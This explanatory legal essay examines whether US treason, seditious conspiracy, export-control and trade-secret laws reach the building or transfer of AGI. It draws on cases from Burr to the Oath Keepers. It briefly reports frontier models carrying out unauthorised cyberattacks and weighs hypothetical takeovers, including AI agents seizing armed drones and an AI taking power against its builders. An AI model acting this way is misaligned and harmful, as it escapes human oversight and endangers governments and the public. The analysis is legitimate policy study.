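# Whether Existing Laws on Treason, Export Control and Technology Theft Apply to Building AGI

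## Why would anyone ask whether building AGI is already illegal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of the people closest to that work expect AGI to make its owner more powerful than a national government. Governments already have laws against overthrowing them, exporting military technology without permission, and stealing industrial secrets for a foreign power. Whether these laws apply to building AGI is unsettled, because legislators wrote most of them with armies, missiles and blueprints in mind, and no court has ruled on whether an AI project could amount to treason or sedition.

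Existing laws matter here partly because there are few new ones. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Donald Trump, but it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also unveiled a bill to ban AI "superintelligence", which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill, described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Its sponsors evidently doubt that existing law is enough, and they may be right, though a new bill is weak evidence of what existing law covers.

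### What the builders expect AGI to do

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by having computers repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's answers become good. The weights are stored in ordinary files that people can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell remote access, so customers use the model over a network without receiving a copy. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone may download.

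Copying also helps explain the claims about power. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. If one copy can do the work of an expert, a large data centre is equivalent to a very large staff of experts under one owner.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page monograph that made him known far outside AI safety circles (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that it was "quite plausible" that individual chief executives would gain the power "to literally coup the US government", though he did not accuse any of them of planning to do so.

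Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point from the government's side in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in the world around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman. They might be entirely obedient or have strange motives of their own. The country stands for AI systems, which can work hundreds of times faster than people. Amodei writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", a line quoted in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). He expected such systems within a year or two of January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

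Politicians have picked up the idea. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," Roll Call reported.

These are forecasts, and the forecasters have interests. Amodei sells AI, and Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund. Nobody has demonstrated a system that could outmatch a government. However, AP reports that frontier models have carried out cyberattacks nobody authorised, which is some evidence of what they can do and of how imperfectly their owners control them. The legal question also doesn't depend on the forecasts coming true. If a builder says in public that the product could topple a state, a prosecutor could offer that statement in court as evidence of what the builder believed.

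People may suspect that building AGI is already illegal because the law forbids overthrowing the government and AGI would make its owner able to do so. That argument fails as stated, because crimes against the state depend on what people do and intend, not just on what they are able to do. A demolition contractor may own enough explosive to bring down a courthouse without committing a crime. But the contractor needs a licence for the explosive, because some laws regulate dangerous capacity before anyone misuses it. The remaining question is which capacities those laws cover.

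### Three families of law

Laws against treason and seditious conspiracy protect the government. Under US law, a person who owes allegiance to the United States commits treason by levying war against it, or by adhering to its enemies and giving them aid and comfort. Seditious conspiracy is an agreement by two or more people to use force to overthrow the US government or oppose its authority.

Export controls protect a state's hold over technology that could strengthen its rivals. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern military items and the technical data behind them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The only direct test of any of these laws on frontier AI so far was a June 2026 export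 control order against two AI models.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. Stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government is a separate, more serious crime called economic espionage. Such theft is already a concern in AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might secure such a project, makes the sweeping assessment that all the country's frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National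 Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Fear of theft has also contributed to proposals for a state-run AGI project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The law would apply quite differently to a state project than to a private one, because a government can hardly commit treason against itself, and it grants the export licences that a private firm has to ask for.

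Treason law was written to stop people from attacking the state, export control law to stop them from arming a rival, and technology theft law to stop them from stealing technology from its owner. None of the three limits how powerful a person or company may lawfully become.

### Five questions to put to any statute

Whether a law covers an AI project depends on whom the law applies to, what thing is involved, what act the law forbids, what state of mind it requires, and where the act takes place. Suppose an engineer at an American lab copies a frontier model's weights onto a drive and gives the drive to a foreign government official.

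Only someone who owes allegiance to the United States can commit treason, so whether an engineer could commit it depends largely on the engineer's citizenship and residence. Trade-secret law does not require allegiance.

The three kinds of law differ in what they cover. Treason requires no particular object, since a traitor can help an enemy with money, maps or food. Export law relies largely on lists of controlled items, so the outcome depends on whether the model's weights fall under an entry. Trade-secret law applies only if the weights were secret to begin with, which rules out open-weight models.

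The export rules and the law on economic espionage cover different acts. Under the export rules, the drive need not cross a border. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the rules treat as an export to that person's country. For economic espionage, the relevant act is the taking.

The laws differ in the state of mind they require. To prove treason, a prosecutor would have to show that the engineer intended to betray the country. To prove economic espionage, the prosecutor would have to show that the engineer intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. But BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without showing that anybody meant to break the rules. The required state of mind matters most in the second half of Amodei's picture, in which the machines have motives of their own, because nobody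 would have intended the result if an AI system seized power against its builders' wishes.

Whether American law applies depends partly on where the handover happens. It clearly covers a handover in California, but it covers a handover in Singapore of a model trained in a third country only if Congress extended the particular statute that far, or if the rule applies to the item wherever it goes.

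A lab could instead train AGI in its own data centre in Nevada, keep the weights, hire only Americans and plan only to sell access to domestic customers. That would involve no enemy, export, theft or plan to use force. This is the case that worries Aschenbrenner, and the three families of law apply to it least.

### A crime, a licence and a lawsuit

"Illegal" can mean several things, and which meaning applies determines how quickly a government could act against an AGI project and how much it would have to prove.

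To convict someone of a crime such as treason or economic espionage, a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The penalty can be prison. The process is slow and mostly deals with what the accused has already done or agreed to do.

Under a licence rule, an agency decides in advance that some transaction needs permission, and a company that goes ahead without it breaks the law, however harmless its purpose. The trade in AI chips is a current example. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. In November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule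 to address a gap that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials had loosened the policy and tightened it again within a year, while proposals to fix limits by statute were still before Congress.

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre firm based in Singapore, illustrates both procedures. The company faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A conviction would require proof before a jury. Commerce needed no jury to put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 23 November 2026. Exporters may not send specified goods to parties on that list without a licence.

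If someone takes a lab's model weights, the lab can sue them under trade-secret law without the government's involvement. The lab has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, and it can win money or a court order forbidding further use. But only the owner can sue, so a citizen who fears what a lab is building cannot use trade-secret law to stop it, and a lab that wants to keep a breach quiet can choose not to sue.

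### Why the law's vocabulary is a poor guide

Searching the statute book for "AGI" or "superintelligence" is a misleading way to find out whether building AGI is already illegal. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) advises people who draft and interpret legislation that there is no single correct legal definition of AI, and that the choice of definition can greatly change a law's scope and enforcement.

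The oddest case is Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump's stated reason was that the technology is "not artificial" and is "very powerful", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new name did not change what the law covers. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that Congress had already given "artificial intelligence". It does not apply to statutes, and agencies need not alter existing regulations.

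The definition it borrows, from the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, is broad. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Because the definition sets no level of capability, it covers both a program that suggests films and a frontier model, and would also cover AGI. The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026) also repeats it almost word for word.

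Superintelligence usually means theoretical AI that surpasses even AGI, and Sanders and Casar use the word in roughly that way. Six days after they unveiled their bill, the executive branch adopted nearly the same word for a much broader range of systems, including film recommenders. If the bill were read with the President's meaning, it would appear to ban spam filters.

The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose statutory language defining "Super Intelligence" by its capabilities. The draft goes to the President and need not be published, and no text appears to have become public by 5 December. It would bind nobody until Congress enacted it. Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, will make the term mandatory. A binding requirement would probably need a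 formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

Congress has put AGI into federal law without defining it. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI. The committee's tasks include writing policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and studying adversaries' pursuit of it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI. It takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2019 defence act rather than using the definition behind Trump's order. No American statute in force appears to define AGI, so a prosecutor or an agency would have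 to show that an AGI project falls under some other legal term.

California law does define "frontier model". The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Computing power was meant to indicate capability, but it no longer does so reliably. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December 2026, put most of the Claude models the company released that year below the threshold, including some that had advanced the state of the art. That comparison counts reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's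 Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still counts as a "frontier developer" under the Act. But a company could in principle reach the frontier without crossing 10^26 operations, and California's definition would then miss it. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes, the National Law Review notes.

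## Could building or sharing AGI be treason?

Building AGI is almost certainly not treason under US law, even if the builder expects to become more powerful than the government. Giving AGI to a foreign state could be treason, but only if that state is fighting the United States. The Constitution's drafters deliberately defined treason narrowly, and Congress cannot widen the definition.

### The definition

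Article III, section 3 of the Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or giving aid and comfort to its enemies. A court can convict only if two witnesses testify to the same "overt Act", meaning something the accused outwardly did, or if the accused confesses in open court. The criminal statute (*18 U.S.C. § 2381*, on FindLaw) sets the penalty at death, or at least five years in prison and a fine of at least $10,000. Anyone convicted also loses the right to hold federal office.

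During the Revolution, the Constitution's drafters had seen some states pass treason laws so broad that a person could break them by voicing an opinion. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court said the drafters feared that governments might use the charge against peaceful opponents, and that juries might convict innocent people out of passion or on perjured evidence. So they put the definition of treason in the Constitution itself, where neither Congress nor the courts can add to it.

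A law that declared it treason to train a model above some size would therefore be invalid. Congress could still make the training a different crime and punish it just as heavily. Rufus King made the general point at the Constitutional Convention that a legislature could punish acts as severely under names other than treason. But the Court in *Cramer* cautioned that Congress could not avoid the two-witness rule just by giving treason another name.

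### Levying war takes more than a plan

In 1806 Aaron Burr, a former vice-president, was recruiting men for an expedition down the Mississippi. Its target may have been Spanish Mexico, New Orleans or both. The army seized two of Burr's associates, Erick Bollman and Samuel Swartwout, and the government accused them of treason. Swartwout had reportedly said that Burr was "levying an armed body of 7,000 men".

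Chief Justice John Marshall ordered their release in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Bollman & Swartwout* (1807). Marshall wrote that conspiring to overthrow the government by force is a grave crime but not treason. Levying war requires "an actual assemblage of men" for the treasonable purpose, and enlisting them is not enough. The case therefore depended partly on what Swartwout had meant by "levying", which the majority concluded was signing men up, not gathering them. Marshall thought that individuals travelling separately to a meeting place would probably not count as an assemblage, but that groups marching to it would.

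A jury acquitted Burr of treason later that year. Marshall's opinion of 31 August, printed in *Trial of Aaron Burr*, reviewed the opinions of earlier judges who had treated force as part of the crime. That October, in *United States v. Burr et al*, the federal circuit court in Virginia explained that people can levy war without fighting a battle. Men who have assembled for war, are "in a posture of war" and intend to levy war have already done so.

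Judges still rely on these old cases. A 2025 appeals court opinion in *J.G.G. v. Trump* cited *Ex parte Bollman & Swartwout* for its description of levying war as a "military enterprize".

The amount of force makes no difference. Marshall quoted an earlier judge, Samuel Chase, who had said that any force used to carry out the plan was sufficient, whether or not it was enough to succeed. A hundred farmers who march on the capital with muskets to overthrow the government are therefore levying war. Treason law does not apply to building AGI mainly because a company does not levy war by owning a machine that could defeat the army, so long as it does not use the machine.

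### Could someone levy war with AI agents?

Training a model brings people together, but normally to build a product. Even if a lab's founder secretly wanted to depose the government and trained the model for that purpose, the training would still resemble recruiting soldiers or buying muskets, which is preparation. The closest precedent for treating equipping as levying war is probably *United States v. Greathouse* (1863), which the Court listed in *Cramer*. In that case, a federal court held that fitting out and sailing a privateer, a privately owned warship, was levying war. But the defendants had done more than equip the ship, and the country was in a civil war.

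Suppose the founder then deploys the model. Thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, cut the army's communications and take control of armed drones. If the drones fire on government forces, that is plainly force. If 20 employees run the attack together from a control room, a prosecutor can also show an assembly of people. Marshall's opinion would then cover distant helpers too, because once war has begun, everyone in the conspiracy who plays any part, "however minute, or however remote from the scene of action", is a traitor.

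The treason case is harder to make against a founder who launches the same attack alone, because software is not an "assemblage of men". A prosecutor could reply that Marshall required an assembly only because nobody in 1807 could make war single-handed, and that the Constitution refers to levying war, not to assembling. That is a good argument, but the founder's lawyer would cite Marshall's warning to judges not to extend treason "by construction to doubtful cases". If the attack damaged only computer networks, it would also be unclear whether it counted as force. No court has decided either question.

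The same rules would apply to an official who turned a government-run AGI project against the government, because the statute has no exception for officeholders. They would not apply if the AI seized power against everyone's wishes, because an AI owes no allegiance.

Even where the law of levying war applies, police could arrest the founder for treason only once the attack was under way. If the attack succeeded, there might be no government left to prosecute the founder.

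### What counts as helping an enemy

The rules on aiding enemies matter more for people who share AI, and the Supreme Court interpreted them in three cases that arose from the Second World War.

Anthony Cramer, a naturalised American born in Germany, met an old friend named Werner Thiel in New York in June 1942. Thiel had just landed from a German submarine with a team of saboteurs. FBI agents watched Cramer drink and talk with Thiel and another saboteur, and a jury convicted Cramer of treason. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four.

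Justice Robert Jackson's majority opinion divided the crime into two elements. The accused must give the enemy aid and comfort, and must intend to betray the United States by doing so. A citizen who hopes the enemy wins but does nothing to help is not a traitor. Neither is one who organises a strike in a weapons factory without meaning to betray the country, even if the strike helps the enemy.

Two witnesses must also testify to an act that gave aid. The agents could testify only that the men had met, drunk and talked. Cramer had taken about $3,600 of Thiel's money for safekeeping, which looks much more like aid, but the prosecution withdrew that allegation because it lacked the necessary proof.

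Hans Haupt did more for his son Herbert, another of the saboteurs. He sheltered Herbert for six days and helped him buy a car and get a job at a factory that made lenses for bomb sights. In *Haupt v. United States* (1947) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Haupt's conviction. Shelter and a car are ordinary things for a father to provide, but a saboteur needs both. The trial judge had told the jurors to acquit if Haupt meant only to help his son "as an individual", but they convicted him after hearing evidence that he had said he would rather kill his son than send him to fight Germany.

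Tomoya Kawakita, a citizen of both the United States and Japan, was an interpreter for a private Japanese nickel company during World War II, where he beat American prisoners, sometimes to make them work faster. In *Kawakita v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that he had contributed little to Japanese war production but upheld his treason conviction. An act that aids the enemy when the person performs it can still qualify even if the enemy's project didn't need it or it was part of an attempt that failed. President Eisenhower later commuted Kawakita's death sentence to life imprisonment, according to History News Network's *First US Citizen Indicted for Treason Since WWII Era*.

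By these standards, giving an enemy a frontier model's weights would easily count as aid if the enemy's forces could use them to plan attacks or break into networks. It would probably count even if the enemy already had a model nearly as good.

### Why a rival is not an enemy

"Enemies" in the treason clause include governments at war with the United States, as FindLaw's *Treason Under the Constitution* explains, but not every government that American officials distrust. *Cramer* supports this reading, because the Court took its definition of aid and comfort from a British treason trial in which the judge described an act that strengthens the enemy "in the conduct of a war". China is the main American rival in AI, but the two countries are not at war.

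It is less clear whether Congress must have declared the war. In October 2006 a grand jury indicted Adam Gadahn, a Californian who had appeared in al-Qaeda videos, for treason and providing material support to a terrorist organisation, as JURIST's *US terror suspect indicted on treason, material support charges* (2006) reported. The Justice Department evidently thought that open hostilities were enough, even with a group that was not a state, but Gadahn never stood trial, so no court tested the theory. The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued that prosecutors should have accused him of levying war rather than giving aid and comfort to the enemy, because treating propaganda as aid and comfort raises free-speech problems.

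The Rosenberg case is a useful comparison for AGI because it concerned the most powerful technology of its day. Prosecutors accused Julius and Ethel Rosenberg of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. EBSCO's *Treason* notes that the charge was conspiracy to commit espionage, not treason. The Soviet Union had been an American ally during the Second World War, and the Cold War never became an open war between the two countries. The prosecutors' choice suggests that a rival does not become an "enemy" because the technology it receives is important, although the choice is not a court ruling on that word. The narrow definition of treason did not save the Rosenbergs from execution.

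Prosecutors still avoid treason charges. In March 2026 a Marine Corps veteran pleaded not guilty to sending secret defence information to two people, one of them believed to be in China. The charge is wilful transmission of national defence information, which carries up to ten years in prison per count (Katz, 2026, *Marine Veteran Indicted on Charges of Sending Secrets to China*).

In October 2026, prosecutors charged an Energy Department employee with attempting to provide material support to the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. KIRO 7's *Richland resident, federal worker, charged with supporting a terrorist group* (2026) reports that the State Department had designated the group a terrorist organisation in 2025. For that charge, prosecutors can rely on the designation and do not have to show that the Houthis are "enemies" in the constitutional sense.

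### A rare charge

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of American treason convictions. The FBI's figure in 2006 was eight, according to Salemme's *Acts of Betrayal*, but that is probably too low. The convictions listed in *Cramer*, plus those of Haupt and Kawakita, already come to at least eight, and they don't include the Americans convicted after World War II of broadcasting for Germany or Japan. FindLaw says the government has brought treason charges 30 times, while EBSCO says about 35 cases have been tried. These counts clearly use different methods, but all of them are small.

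The last federal treason indictment was Gadahn's, and it was the only one since the years just after the Second World War. *Terrorism, Not Treason* (2025), a law journal article, explains this by arguing that when legal or political limits make a charge hard to use, new charges replace it. Someone who gave AGI to a hostile power would probably face one of the newer charges even if prosecutors could also charge treason.

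### Who owes allegiance

Kawakita argued that he owed the United States no allegiance while living in Japan, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that a citizen owes allegiance "wherever he may reside". Americans can end that duty only by giving up their citizenship. An American researcher at a lab in Singapore or Beijing could therefore commit treason there.

Foreigners who live in the United States also owe it allegiance for as long as they stay. The rule comes from *Carlisle v. United States* (1872), in which British subjects living in Alabama sued for the proceeds of 65 bales of cotton that Union forces had seized. During the Civil War, the men had made saltpetre in a cave and sold it to the Confederacy, and one of their bills stated that it was for making gunpowder. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that they had aided the rebellion and could have faced prosecution for treason, but a presidential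 pardon had since protected them, and they recovered the proceeds.

Like the saltpetre makers, a Canadian engineer who lives in California and works for an American lab owes the United States temporary allegiance. A hacker who steals the lab's weights from abroad, and who has never lived in the United States or been a citizen, owes it no allegiance. In *Green v. United States*, also decided in 1872, the Court of Claims repeated that treason is a breach of allegiance, whether permanent or temporary.

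Whether a company can commit treason appears to be undecided. Under federal law, "whoever" in a statute includes companies unless the context indicates otherwise, and here it probably does. In *Carlisle* the Court defined allegiance as a duty that "the individual" owes, and the minimum sentence for treason includes five years in prison, which a company cannot serve. If so, prosecutors would have to charge the executives and engineers personally.

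### One engineer, in peace and in war

Suppose the engineer who gives a foreign official a drive holding a frontier model's weights is an American citizen, two colleagues see the handover, and the engineer has written messages hoping for the defeat of the United States.

An engineer who gives a model's weights to a foreign government in peacetime does not commit treason, however good the evidence, because that foreign state is not an enemy. The engineer would face charges under espionage or trade secret laws. If war with that state broke out a month later, the original handover would still not be treason. But if the engineer then sent the same government an improved version of the weights, that would be a new act in aid of an enemy. Prosecutors could use the engineer's old messages as evidence of intent, because the Supreme Court allowed similar evidence against Haupt.

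If the handover takes place during a war with that state, most of the elements are easy to satisfy, because the state is an enemy and the weights are aid. An engineer who did it only for money would have a weak defence, since the Court held in *Carlisle* that a seller who knows the buyer's treasonable purpose cannot plead a different aim for the sale. An engineer who claimed to be helping a cousin at the enemy's lab would have to persuade a jury that this was the motive, as Haupt failed to do.

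The prosecution could still fail for lack of the right kind of proof. An engineer might upload the weights from home instead of handing over a drive in front of colleagues. Server records could leave no reasonable doubt about who did it, but the Constitution requires two witnesses to the act itself. The Court explained in *Haupt* that testimony about a separate act, from which a jury could infer the crime, is not enough. Two experts who examined the records afterwards would arguably be giving that kind of testimony. Unless the engineer confessed in open court, a treason charge might fail on evidence that would easily prove an ordinary crime. The delegates to the Convention adopted the two-witness rule even though James Wilson, one of the drafters, had warned them that treason by "traitorous correspondence with an Enemy" could be very hard to prove.

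A treason charge would also be difficult to sustain if the supposed foreign official were an undercover FBI agent, because *Cramer* requires that the accused actually gave aid, and the enemy would have received nothing. The Court left open whether attempted treason is a crime.

A colleague who knows about treason may have a legal duty to report it. Under the U.S. Code's *Misprision of treason* (2023) provision, anyone who owes allegiance to the United States and knows that someone has committed treason must tell the President, a governor or a judge as soon as possible. A person who conceals it can go to prison for up to seven years.

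Publishing the weights for anyone to download during a war is harder to judge. The company would know that the enemy would take a copy, and *Carlisle* suggests that people intend the results they knowingly bring about. But the saltpetre makers sold directly to the Confederacy, while an open release also serves many harmless users. *Cramer* protects people whose acts help the enemy if they don't intend to betray their country. A court would probably look for evidence that the company wanted the enemy to benefit. Congress could avoid this difficulty by prohibiting such releases in wartime, since the Court in *Cramer* accepted that a law may forbid dangerous acts to "the loyal and the disloyal alike".

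## Could a plan to displace a government with AGI be seditious conspiracy or rebellion?

A plan to displace a government with AGI is seditious conspiracy if at least two people agree to carry it out by force. The crime is complete once they agree, whereas treason law does not cover people who only plan a war against the government. A lab that builds AGI without such an agreement does not commit seditious conspiracy, however powerful the system becomes, and neither does a company that comes to dominate the government by getting rich.

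### Crimes short of treason

Congress passed the first version of the seditious conspiracy law in July 1861, about 100 days after the Civil War began. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. Rhodes* (2022) that treason was hard to prove and the government had few other charges to bring against supporters of the rebellion.

The law is now section 2384 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It covers conspiracies to levy war against the United States or to use force to overthrow the government, oppose its authority, stop or delay the execution of any federal law, or seize federal property. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The general federal conspiracy law requires prosecutors to show that somebody took at least one step to carry out the plan, but section 2384 does not.

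Section 2383 applies to anyone who incites, starts, assists or takes part in a rebellion or insurrection against the United States, or gives aid or comfort to one. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and anyone convicted is barred from federal office for life. One person acting alone can break this law, but a secret plan is probably not enough, because the section covers starting or helping a rebellion, not agreeing to start one. Prosecutors hardly ever use it. *What Happens if the Biden Administration Prosecutes and Convicts Donald Trump*, a law review article written soon after Trump's first term, discussed it as a possible charge over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Justice Department later brought more than 1,500 cases over the attack but charged nobody with rebellion.

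Section 2385 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to advocate overthrowing the federal government, or any state or local one, by force. It also covers publishing such advocacy with intent to cause an overthrow, and organising or knowingly joining a group that teaches it. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, plus a five-year ban on federal employment. On its face this is the broadest of the three sections, but the Supreme Court has narrowed it. Prosecutors used it against leaders of the Communist Party, and the Court upheld the first major convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). Six years later, in *Yates v. United States*, it overturned the convictions of 14 more party members. The Court held that the law covers urging people to take action, now or in the future, but not teaching that revolution is right in principle.

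The next section of the code, the more obscure 2386, requires any organisation that aims to seize a government by force to register with the Attorney General and list its weapons, its members' insignia and its "existing and proposed aims". Failing to register can bring five years in prison. In theory this would apply to a company whose leaders planned a coup. But registering would amount to confessing, so the company could object that the Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

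Domestic terrorism is not a separate federal crime, so a prosecutor would have to charge an AI lab with something else. Section 2331(5) of Title 18 defines the term as acts dangerous to human life that already break a criminal law and appear intended to coerce the public or the government, but it sets no penalty.

### How prosecutors proved it against the Oath Keepers

The best recent guide to section 2384 is the prosecution of the Oath Keepers, a far-right group whose members joined the attack on the Capitol while Congress was counting the 2020 electoral votes.

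Prosecutors relied mainly on the clause about the execution of federal laws. They argued that the defendants had agreed to use force to stop the laws on the transfer of presidential power from taking effect. They did not accuse the defendants of trying to overthrow the government, which would have been harder to prove.

Much of the evidence came from the defendants' own words. Oath Keepers founder Stewart Rhodes and others used encrypted messages to plan their trip to Washington, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Oath Keepers and Oath Keepers Member Found Guilty*. Members trained in paramilitary tactics, and some marched up the Capitol steps in formation. Others waited outside the city with guns they were ready to bring in. Rhodes never entered the building. But jurors heard a recording made afterwards in which he said, "We should have brought rifles," as KIOS's *Trump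 administration moves to erase Jan. 6 riot convictions for seditious conspiracy* (2026) reported.

In November 2022, a jury convicted Rhodes and one other leader of seditious conspiracy, and Mehta later sentenced Rhodes to 18 years. The same jury acquitted three other defendants of that charge but convicted them of other felonies, so the jurors did not treat everyone who joined the riot as part of the conspiracy. A second jury convicted four more members in January 2023, and a third convicted leaders of another far-right group, the Proud Boys. Keppler, in *Breathing New Life Into an Old Statute*, counted ten jury convictions in the three trials, plus four guilty pleas.

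None of the jury convictions still stands. Trump pardoned the Proud Boys' former chairman in January 2025 and commuted the others' sentences, which freed them from prison but left their convictions in place. In April 2026 the Justice Department asked the courts to throw out those remaining convictions because it no longer considered the prosecutions "in the interests of justice", according to CBS News' *DOJ moves to dismiss Jan. 6 convictions against former Proud Boys*. An appeals court set the judgments aside in May and returned the cases to the trial judges. Judge Timothy Kelly dismissed the Proud Boys case on 10 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge tosses remnants of Proud Boys seditious conspiracy case* (2026). Mehta dismissed the Oath Keepers case on 4 August but wrote that the government was asking the court to absolve the defendants of "crimes against the United States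 itself", as quoted in ABC News' *Judge criticizes the Justice Department* (2026).

We can learn little from the dismissals about what section 2384 means. Representative Jamie Raskin, who opposed the government's request, pointed out that the government had identified no legal or factual defect in the verdicts, according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court allows impeachment manager to argue against DOJ*. The two judges' readings of the law therefore remain useful, although they don't bind other courts and the appeals court never reviewed them. The dismissals do show that a president can undo a sedition case against political allies, which matters if the people plotting with AGI are close to the president.

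### What counts as force

Most of section 2384 depends on the word "force", which the section does not define. Judge Kelly considered its meaning at length in *United States v. Nordean* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, before the Proud Boys trial. One defendant argued that every earlier case had involved guns or weapons of mass destruction. Kelly replied that the law requires neither. The force can be against property as well as people, so conspirators who plan to blow up a government building to stop the officials inside from working are guilty, even if the plan would have failed.

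By this reasoning, using AI agents to turn armed drones on government troops is force, and so is a cyberattack that makes a military generator explode, because it causes the same damage as a bomb. A cyberattack that only deletes files or locks officials out of their accounts is as doubtful a case here as under treason law. Kelly compared section 2384 with other criminal laws in which courts have interpreted "force" as physical force, and a defence lawyer would say that nothing physical had happened. The prosecution could answer that an army without communications is as helpless as one whose radio masts have been blown up.

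If the plotters take control of the drones and threaten to use them but never fire, a court might conclude that the threat alone is not enough. An 1871 version of the law covered people who used "force, intimidation, or threat" to stop the execution of federal laws, but the present section mentions only force. If the plotters had agreed to fire unless the government gave in, though, they would have agreed to use force. Prosecutors could also use section 372 of the same title, which covers conspiracies to keep federal officers from their duties by force, intimidation or threat, and carries up to six years in prison.

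The force must also be aimed at the government. In *Baldwin v. Franks* (1887), the defendant had conspired to drive Chinese labourers out of a California town, although a treaty obliged the United States to protect them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not a conspiracy against the government, because the force was aimed at the labourers. According to Mehta's opinion, an appeals court applied the same rule in *Haywood v. United States* (1920) to a plot against companies that supplied the government in wartime. An AI lab that sabotaged a rival's data centre would therefore not commit seditious conspiracy, even if the rival worked for the Pentagon.

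Disobeying the law is not enough either. If Congress banned training runs above some size and a lab secretly carried on, the lab would be breaking the ban without using force. If its guards fought off federal inspectors, they would be using force, but Kelly held that the conspirators must aim to stop a law from operating altogether, not just in their own case. Guards who defended one data centre might be guilty only of assaulting federal officers. However, Kelly also held that stopping the count of electoral votes once was enough, because that law operates at only one time and place. A prosecutor could make a similar argument about a government order that applied to a single lab.

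The section does not cover economic power. An AGI company might earn so much that the government came to depend on it for tax revenue, weapons and computing, and ministers might then do whatever its chief executive wanted. That could end democratic government in practice without anyone using force.

### Could a lab rely on free speech or thin evidence?

One argument that prosecutors could not convict an AI lab relies on the Supreme Court's protection of radical speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who talked about taking revenge on the government. It held that a state may punish people for advocating crime only if they mean to bring about "imminent lawless action" and are likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), it protected an antiwar demonstrator who had shouted about taking the street later, because "later" was not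 imminent. Nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive, so a researcher who says it will or should replace governments is talking about an indefinite future.

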